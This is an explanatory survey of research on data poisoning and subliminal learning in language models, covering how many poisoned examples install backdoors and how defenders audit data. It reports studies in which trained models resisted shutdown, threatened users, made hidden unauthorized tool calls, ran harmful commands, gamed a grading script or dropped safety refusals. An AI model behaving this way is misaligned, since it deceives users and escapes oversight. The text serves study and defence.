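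The effect of a set of examples also depends on the rest of the dataset. Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with smaller models and put the name Michael in front of every request that got an outdated bird name. After training on 600 such examples, the models answered Michael's questions on other topics in a nineteenth-century style at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name still in use. This raised the rate for Michael to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma-3-4b, while the rate for other names stayed low.

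They explain this with ridge regression, the learner from the section on learners that optimize. Suppose the old-fashioned style is the sum of two contributions, one from the bird task and one from the name Michael. The two always occur together in the 600 examples, so the data determine only their sum. A weak regularizer then gives more credit to the stronger feature. If the task is three times as strong as the name, the task gets 90% of the credit and the name gets 10%. The test questions mention Michael but not birds, so little of the style appears. The added examples contain the task without the style, which moves nearly all the credit to Michael.

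Datasets with unexpected effects are also easy to produce in bulk. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 prompts and responses that would induce each of eight chosen behaviors, such as threatening the user and resisting shutdown, in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one method, a language model repeatedly edits a description of a dataset, and the search keeps the descriptions whose data work best. They found 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

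Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviors each would induce. In 63% of cases, they named a behavior that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets induced several. About 72% of all the datasets also worked on five other models, but the figure was only 53% for datasets whose target behavior none of three AI auditors could pick from a list. Many of the induced behaviors remained fairly rare, however, and some didn't reappear when training was repeated on the same data.

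### Traits carried by numbers

Someone who reads the bird names could in principle guess the effect. Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed even that possibility in an experiment they called subliminal learning, where the "teacher" is a language model and nobody selects its examples for what they teach.

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
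3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt.

The student then names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before. The data can easily hold such a signal. A list of ten three-digit numbers can hold about 100 bits, so 10,000 lists can hold about a million, while picking one favorite out of 50 animals takes fewer than 6. The system prompt slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher writes, and the student learns those changes, even though the teacher doesn't deliberately encode anything.

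Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the student must start from the same model. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step, $\varepsilon\Delta$. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step toward the teacher's output, with learning rate $\eta$ and squared loss, moves by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the two steps' directions is

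$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the two steps overlap at all and are small enough, the student also improves on the objective that gave the teacher its trait.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, shows the role of the shared start. Its fondness for cats is $b$, and its output on number lists is $a + b$. A teacher with $b = 0.2$ outputs 0.2 on the lists. A student with the same structure learns to match this by raising both weights to 0.1, so it acquires half the teacher's fondness for cats. A student whose output on the lists is $a - b$ matches the teacher by raising $a$ to 0.1 and lowering $b$ to −0.1, so its fondness for cats falls.

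The theorem covers a single small step by a teacher that has itself been trained. Most experiments use many steps and a teacher that has only been given a system prompt, so the theorem does not guarantee their results, though they mostly fit it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo, a model from a different family. The students named both animals less often after training, with cats falling from 2.0% to 1.2% and tigers from 8.4% to 2.6%.

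Even between copies of one model, only some traits transfer. The same paper found that a trait tends to transfer if it can be induced by adding a fixed vector, derived from the teacher, to the model's activations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's. Abilities and behaviors can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students became better at counting letters and acquired a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. Soft labels can carry more information about such traits than sampled numbers because they reveal the teacher's probabilities directly.

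### How much unique data the transfer needs

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of an added matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can change the original. With 10,000 lists, animal preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

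Later experiments show that "artifact" is too strong a word. When they used a different learning rate for each rank, models trained at low ranks picked up the trait from 10,000 lists. Higher ranks needed more lists, but 250,000 were enough for every rank. As the number of lists grew toward a million, training all the weights came close to the same result.

Adding new lists works better than repeating the same ones. Forty passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800, even though the student saw nearly eight times as many lists, counting repeats. A finding by Schrodi and colleagues may explain this. They traced the transfer to the few positions where the teacher and the untrained student would predict different numbers, and the transfer disappeared when they left those positions out of training. Repeating a list adds no such positions, but a new list can, much as each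 new example lets the cautious learner rule out more concepts.

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends heavily on context. A Qwen model originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to as much as 50% when it was tested with the system prompt used in training, but only to about 13% with no system prompt.

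Adding data without a trait can do more to instill it than adding more data with it. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to speak German and had it generate 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained on these lists never answered in German, and with 100,000 such lists it did so at most 4% of the time. When the researchers instead combined the original 5,000 with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. By contrast, Gemma-3-4b trained only on 100,000 of the teacher's lists answered in German 74% of the time in one run. The minimum number of examples therefore depends on the student and the rest of the training data as well as the trait.

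### Selecting ordinary examples

Number lists look odd in a chatbot's training set, but *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce similar effects with real examples from an ordinary preference dataset. Each example is a prompt $p$ with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

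Their method, logit-linear selection, begins with a system prompt $s$ that describes the desired behavior, such as "You really love owls." A selector model $M$ then scores each pair by how much this prompt would strengthen its preference for $r^+$:

$$\left[\log \frac{\Pr_M(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\Pr_M(r^- \mid p, s)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\Pr_M(r^+ \mid p)}{\Pr_M(r^- \mid p)}\right].$$

If $r^+$ is normally twice as likely as $r^-$, and 2.2 times as likely with the owl prompt, the score is $\log 1.1$, or about 0.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and a student trains on them without the system prompt.

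*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments that kept the top tenth of Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants, and removed every pair that mentioned the target animal. The student model still mentioned the animal in unrelated answers, such as a warning about "the elephant in the bushes" in advice on personal budgeting. Another selection, which contained only English, made students respond in another language. A third made a student answer like a tyrant. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that data chosen this way strengthen the target trait more than a random subset does.

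The explanation rests on an approximate regularity in language models. One can represent a system prompt as a vector $\phi(s)$ and a prompt with its response as a vector $\psi(p, r)$, with about 10,000 coordinates each, so that

$$\log \Pr_M(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

The owl prompt then moves the model in the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. A pair's score measures how far training on that pair pushes the model in that direction. Nearly every pair pushes the model slightly toward or away from owls, whatever its topic.

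In a random subset, these small pushes mostly cancel. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of 10,000 random pairs typically add up to within about 100 of zero, while those of the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 100,000 add up to about 17,500. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, if the regularity and some milder conditions hold, training on the selected pairs shifts the student's preferences in much the same direction as the system prompt would.

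The effect crosses model families because different models have similar vectors $\psi$ for the same text. A pair that pushes the selector toward owls will therefore tend to push another model toward them too. Number lists did not carry the effect across families in the tests with OLMo and Qwen, probably because different models' vectors are less similar for arbitrary digits than for sentences. That would fit the results in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, where normal-looking text carried positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another.

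Selection works less well on ordinary prompt-response pairs, which have no rejected alternative. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since most of the pairs push a model in similar directions. Ye and colleagues tried selecting from such pairs for their eight behaviors, and it worked for four.

### What reading the data can reveal

| | Number lists | Logit-linear selection |
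|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples | a model that has the trait | an existing dataset |
| What carries the trait | small shifts in which numbers appear | which pairs remain in the dataset |
| Effect in another model family | none in the OLMo and Qwen tests | yes |
| Effect of a higher LoRA rank | more unique data needed | stronger transfer in one test |

Reading a dataset does not always reveal what it teaches. The same list of numbers can give one model a preference for cats and leave another unchanged, though nothing in the list relates to cats. A description of the list alone therefore cannot fully account for what it teaches, because that also depends on the model being trained. This limits the danger, since the list has little effect on a model with a different starting point.

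Logit-linear selection leaves the text readable and every example genuine. A reader who understands every pair can still miss the effect, because it comes from tens of thousands of small influences that would have canceled out in the full dataset. Deleting the pairs that mention owls doesn't help, since the others bias the model the same way. A reader would have to compare the selection with the pairs left out to notice the bias, or already suspect owls and score the data for them. A later section describes attempts to recover the hidden trait from the data without knowing what to look for.

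## Attack budgets: how many poisoned examples are enough

The selected preference pairs in the previous section made up the student's whole training set. Most attackers control much less, because they can only add some examples to data that somebody else collects. The key quantity is therefore the attack budget, the smallest amount of poisoned data that installs a given behavior.

### Budgets by number and by share

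Mei and Zhu's attacker, a teacher who controls only part of the training data, could alter the victim's examples as well as add new ones. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives a version in which the attacker can only add. The attacker looks for poisoned data $D_p$ such that

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p,\ \theta).$$

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) likewise treats poisoning as training nested inside a search for data.

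Researchers give the size of $D_p$ either as a number of examples or as a share of the training data, and the choice matters. If an attack always takes 1% of the data, the attacker needs 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000 and ten million in a dataset of a billion. But a bigger dataset gives no protection against an attack that takes 250 examples whatever the dataset's size.

A small ridge regression shows when to expect each case. Let $b$ be the strength of the model's response to the trigger, where 0 is normal behavior and 1 is the attacker's target. There are $k$ poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the target, and $m$ clean examples that happen to contain the trigger and show normal behavior. A regularizer of strength $\lambda$ pulls $b$ toward 0. The learner minimizes

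$$\tfrac{k}{2}(1-b)^2 + \tfrac{m}{2}\,b^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,b^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{k}{k+m+\lambda}.$$

The rest of the clean data don't affect $b$ because they don't contain the trigger. To reach $b = 0.9$, the attacker needs $k = 9(m+\lambda)$ poisoned examples. With $\lambda = 10$ and a trigger that never occurs in clean data, 90 poisoned examples are enough for a dataset of any size. But if one clean example in 1,000 contains the trigger, the attacker needs 99 poisoned examples for 1,000 clean ones and about 9,100 for a million.

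The attacker therefore needs a fixed number of poisoned examples when the clean data don't contradict the poison, and a fixed share of the dataset when they do. The prior determines that number through $\lambda$. This assumes that $\lambda$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the developer averages the loss over all examples and penalizes large parameters by a fixed amount relative to that average, $\lambda$ grows with the dataset, and the attacker needs a fixed share even when the clean data don't contradict the poison.

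### 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

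The target behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure it, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every model. By then, each model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

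"Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of poisoned examples needed, but the experiment can't show that the number is exactly constant. The minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 in each case, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold between the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens) and the largest (260 billion). A budget set as a fixed share of the training data would have grown 43-fold. Model size also increased with the data, and Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some dilution by clean text. The only runs that varied the amount of data at a fixed model size covered a fourfold range.

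A second set of experiments tested whether poisoning could make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

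They also fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. One version, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. In formulas fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows like $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. By these formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require only about three more poisoned examples for Llama and about five more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers caution that quite different formulas could fit the same data.

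Most of the clean examples in the Llama experiments were harmless instructions. The rest were harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples. No clean example contradicted the poison by showing the model refusing a request that contained the trigger. This corresponds to $m = 0$ in the ridge regression, where the number of poisoned examples needed is also constant.

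The order of the data mattered, however. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, Llama needed more of them after 10,000 ordinary examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

### Further clean training

Training on clean data after poisoning weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though every mixture started with almost perfect success. In Llama, long fine-tuning on clean data brought the success rate close to zero.

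Examples that directly contradict the behavior weaken it much faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that 90 or 180 poisoned examples had taught to switch to German, and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, so weakening the backdoor took about as many examples as installing it. A real defender, however, might not know which behavior to train against.

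In the more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that did survive later training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, one four-billion-parameter model ran it on 22.5% of prompts with the trigger after fine-tuning and on 20.0% after two further stages of training. None of those stages was designed to remove the backdoor.

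### Harder behaviors

The 250-document result concerns a simple behavior in models far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more data, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some do. When Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or from about 500,000 short documents to 2,500, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The 1.4% counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts runs the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. They ran each lower share only once, and an intermediate share had a slightly lower success rate than the lowest one, so the exact figures are noisy.

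In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how many poisoned examples it takes to instill a similar behavior through fine-tuning. When the trigger is present, the agent makes an extra, unauthorized tool call and doesn't mention it to the user. In 161 training runs on one four-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

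Models never learned the behavior from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but they commonly did from about 1,000 upward. The success rate showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, though the amount of benign data varied only fourfold.

Backdoors in small LoRA adapters, which people often share online, can take far fewer examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label prompts as malicious or benign, with a backdoor that changed the label to "benign". With 546 clean examples, 10 poisoned ones had almost no effect, 15 worked 31% of the time, 20 worked 73%, and 25 worked every time.

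| Study | Behavior | Clean data | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | switch to German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 passed 80% success |
| Lelle, 1.5B model | wrong one-word label | 546 examples | 10 failed, 25 worked |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | unauthorized tool call | 795–3,181 examples | under 750 failed, about 1,000 often worked |
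| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | harmful command | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 gave 1.4% success, about 500,000 gave 20% |

### What sets the number

The table fits the idea that complex behaviors need more examples. Changing one label is the simplest behavior listed and took the fewest examples. But the studies also differ in their models, triggers, training methods and definitions of success, and none varied complexity alone. Part of the difficulty may be learning when to act rather than what to do. In the tool-call study, each poisoned conversation had a benign twin with the same request, and only a date in the system prompt indicated which version the model should follow.

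The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can depend on the trigger. With 25 examples, Lelle's attack had an average success rate of 100% with one trigger and 79% with another. Hu and colleagues found a much larger difference in their four-billion-parameter models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average success rate over three runs was 10.5% with one trigger and 92.7% with another.

The budget also depends on the model's prior. On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, Lelle's attack worked 58% of the time with 5 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 15. Five examples had no effect on the smaller model. Hu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of poison, average success with the less effective trigger rose from 2.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.5% at 4 billion. Bringing out a behavior that the model already has but suppresses takes very little data. For example,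 fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples can undo a chat model's safety training.

The number and size of training steps also matter. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. If only the total size of the steps on poisoned data mattered, that number would have fallen to about 6.

Packing many poisoned examples into each training step is inefficient. When every example in each batch was poisoned, Pythia learned to switch languages in about four steps, but at 1,024 examples per batch, those steps used about 4,000 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each step contains.

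Repetition also complicates the count. Lelle's adapters trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, which is between five and six passes over the data, so the 25 poisoned examples appeared about 140 times in total. The pretraining experiments made only one pass.

Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, chance also strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attack budget therefore describes a probability of success rather than a sharp cutoff, and an attacker who can't rerun the victim's training would want to use more than the minimum.

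### Weaker triggers and smaller shares

Seddik and Seddik (2026, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*) studied why such a tiny share can be enough, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Inputs come from two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those inputs by a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the trigger and gives them the other class's label. Seddik and Seddik asked how large $\alpha$, the trigger's strength, has to be for a given $\pi$.

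The answer depends on whether the network learns new features or only reweights the ones it started with. The model is a single unit,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c,$$

where $w\cdot x$ is an ordinary linear classifier and the squared term can detect inputs that lie far out in the direction $u$.

Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero. The poison shifts $w$ in the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. Adding the trigger to a test input moves it a distance $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the output changes by about $\pi\alpha^2$.

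With feature learning, $u$ lines up with the trigger, and the poison makes $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term multiplies this by another $\alpha^2$, so the output changes by about $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the attack equally successful as the share shrinks, the attacker has to keep these quantities constant:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ without feature learning}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ with it}.$$

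If the share of poisoned examples is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. An auditor who assumes no feature learning would therefore overestimate how visible a trigger has to be. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes when the poisoned share is small.

Seddik and Seddik tested the exponents on data drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to three image datasets, and the results matched the predictions. But they poisoned at least 1% of the data, and the poisoned share in language-model pretraining is thousands of times smaller. They also set $u$ to the ideal direction in their proof instead of deriving it from training, although gradient descent found a direction fairly close to it in their experiments.

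They present the result as the theoretical counterpart of the constant number that Souly and colleagues found, but it only makes attacks less sensitive to the share of poisoned data. If the trigger stays the same, keeping $\pi\alpha^4$ constant means keeping the share $\pi$ constant, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the data. In the pretraining experiments, the share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model's standard run to the largest's. By this theory, the trigger needed to be 2.2 times stronger for the largest model, but the experiments used the same phrase throughout. Larger models may respond more strongly to the same phrase, but the theory doesn't include model size.

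The ridge regression suggests that the missing factor is how much clean data varies along the trigger's direction. In the bell-curve model, every clean input varies a little in that direction, so a trigger detector adds some error on clean data, and more clean data means more resistance to the poison. Clean text that never contains the trigger phrase offers no such resistance.

### Clean data that strengthen the poison

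Clean data can even help the attacker. As the previous section described, 5,000 poisoned number lists taught Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German only when Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists for other users. They also varied the poisoned share while keeping the total at 30,000 lists. The model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all were clean or all were poisoned. An attacker or defender who tested the poisoned lists by themselves would wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

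They summarize their explanation, in which clean examples shift the credit for a trait from the task to the trigger, in a formula for how much of the trait the model shows in ordinary chats:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the prior's resistance to a change in response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones, compared with 0% and 72% in the experiment.

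With unlimited matching clean data, the formula becomes $n_p/(n_p + c)$, the same as in ridge regression with a trigger that never occurs in clean data. Clean data can therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples needed, but not to zero. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. Dilution also stops helping once training batches average less than one poisoned example.

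The clean data have to resemble the poisoned examples. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names, which were all that distinguished the poisoned requests from the clean ones.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, extra clean data made the trigger work on new kinds of input. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The trained network classified almost any patched 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without extra clean data. Without the extra data, it classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, which had not carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. An attacker who only cares about inputs like the poisoned ones may therefore not need the extra clean data.

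The effect extends to harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, varying how many showed an assistant gaming a grading script under a system prompt that asked it to. When all the examples did, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth did, and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%.

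In the tool-call study, benign data helped the attacker in a different way, by keeping the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the unauthorized call on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than benign ones stayed within that 2%.

But clean data don't always help the attack. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on subliminal learning in which a trait almost stopped transferring when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. That experiment had no trigger, so the clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones. They also cite a study of preference data in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to install a backdoor that works on every request.

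### What a defender can guarantee

A successful attack shows that the amount of poison it used is enough. If an attack with 100 poisoned documents fails, a different 100 might still have worked, so the failure doesn't show that 100 is safe. A certified defense addresses this by proving that no attack below a certain size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

Seddik and Seddik note that Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) certified a bound on the damage that a corrupted fraction of the data can do. But a limit on average error offers little protection against a backdoor. Triggered inputs are rare in ordinary use, so a model can misbehave on every one of them with almost no effect on its average error.

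A defender can also get a guarantee by number, by training many models and letting them vote:

1. Assign each training example to one of 1,001 groups, by a fixed rule that depends only on that example.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. For each input, return the answer that gets the most votes.

One added example can affect only one group, and therefore at most one vote. If the models vote 800 to 201 for an answer, no set of 299 added examples could have changed the result, because moving 299 votes would still leave a majority of 501 to 500. The proof also covers inputs with triggers, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

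But each model gets only a small part of the data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a defender needs at least 501 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens from the largest pretraining run among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters rather than 13 billion. Voting also works best for short answers from a fixed list, since 501 models would rarely write the same paragraph. Developers of large language models therefore have to rely on methods without these guarantees, such as searching the data for poisoned documents or trying to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model.

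## Auditing the training data

Developers who can't split their data among hundreds of voting models can still audit it for behavior nobody asked for. The simplest audit is to read a random sample.

### Reading a random sample

The largest dataset in the 250-document experiment had 260 billion tokens. Suppose the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens each. The dataset then has $N \approx 155$ million documents, and a random sample of $k$ of them misses all 250 poisoned ones with probability

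$$\left(1 - \frac{250}{N}\right)^k \approx e^{-250k/N}.$$

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one, the auditor needs $k \approx 3N/250$, or about 1.9 million documents. At five minutes per document, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them.

This assumes that the poisoned documents are scattered at random and that the reader recognizes them. A reader who recognizes only half of them needs a sample twice as large. If the attacker could post on only one website, an auditor who samples each site separately may find the poisoned documents much sooner.

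Because the number of poisoned documents the attacker needed hardly grew with the dataset, the auditor's sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset. For the smallest dataset in that experiment, with 6 billion tokens, a sample of about 43,000 documents would be enough.

An automatic filter helps, though less than one might expect from its error rate. A filter that flags every poisoned document and only 1% of the clean ones would still flag about 1.5 million documents. One in 6,200 of those would be poisoned, so the auditor would have to read about 18,500 of them for the same 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document.

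Auditors of training data may want to detect that something is wrong, identify the behavior the data would teach, or find the examples responsible. Sometimes one discovery achieves all three goals. For example, an auditor who finds gibberish after an odd phrase can describe the attack and search other documents for the phrase. Usually, achieving one goal does not achieve the others. A developer may know that a model flatters its users but not which examples taught it to, or may suspect a dataset without knowing what it teaches.

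### A few trusted examples

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) starts with a few examples whose labels an expert has checked. The method reverses Mei and Zhu's poisoning attack by changing training data to repair a model rather than corrupt it. It looks for the smallest set of label changes such that a model trained on the changed data labels the trusted examples correctly and also fits the changed labels.

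Suppose a company has records of ten job applicants with test scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It should have hired everyone above 0.5, but it turned down the applicants at 0.55 and 0.65. The learner considers cutoffs halfway between neighboring scores and picks the one with the fewest errors, which is 0.7. That cutoff fits all ten records, so nothing looks wrong.

An expert now adds one trusted example, an applicant with a score of 0.58 who should be hired. Changing only the label at 0.65 moves the cutoff to 0.6, which still rejects the trusted applicant. Changing only the label at 0.55 leaves data that no cutoff fits. Changing both moves the cutoff to 0.5, which fits all the labels and accepts the trusted applicant, so the method flags exactly the two wrong labels. But if the trusted applicant had scored 0.68, changing the label at 0.65 would have been enough, and the method would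 have missed the error at 0.55.

Larger datasets have too many possible sets of label changes to try them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore let labels change partially and add a penalty for every change. The penalty starts so high that almost nothing changes, and they then halve it repeatedly. The labels that change first are the most suspicious, and the search stops when the list is longer than the expert is willing to check.

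One test used 100 points drawn along a wave with two peaks. The second peak was turned upside down, which corrupted 24 points, and three trusted points were added near one side of it. The method flagged bad points across the whole peak, while two simpler methods flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors. In another test, with 400 handwritten digits of which 133 were mislabeled, the method's first 200 guesses included the right label for more than half of the errors. That took 160 trusted images, which is a lot for a training set of 400.

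When the model gets a trusted example wrong, the auditor has detected a problem, and the search then picks out training examples that may have caused it. But Zhang and colleagues show that the method also flags correct labels when the model is too simple for the task, when the training data hardly cover the region around the trusted examples, or when the model has overfitted noisy data.

The method assumes that training has a single best solution, which is not true of large neural networks. It is also poorly suited to finding backdoors, because only trusted examples that contain the trigger would expose one, and an auditor who already knew the trigger could search the training data for it.

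### Tracing a known behavior to its examples

Data attribution starts from a behavior that somebody has already seen and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The standard tool is the influence function. Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure the behavior of a model with parameters $\theta$. Giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight changes $\phi$, per unit of weight, by about

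$$-\,\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z,\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this is close to the comparison of gradients that LESS uses to select data. The extra factor accounts for how firmly the rest of the training data hold the parameters in place.

Poisoned examples are hard to trace because there are many of them and they all teach the same thing. In the ridge regression from the previous section, the model's response to a trigger that never occurs in clean data is $b = k/(k+\lambda)$, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. With $k = 250$ and $\lambda = 10$, $b$ is about 0.96. Removing one poisoned example lowers $b$ by only 0.00015, although removing all 250 lowers it to zero. Clean examples have no effect on $b$, so ranking examples by their exact effect on $b$ would put the poisoned ones first. But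 estimates of these effects have to be very precise to produce that ranking.

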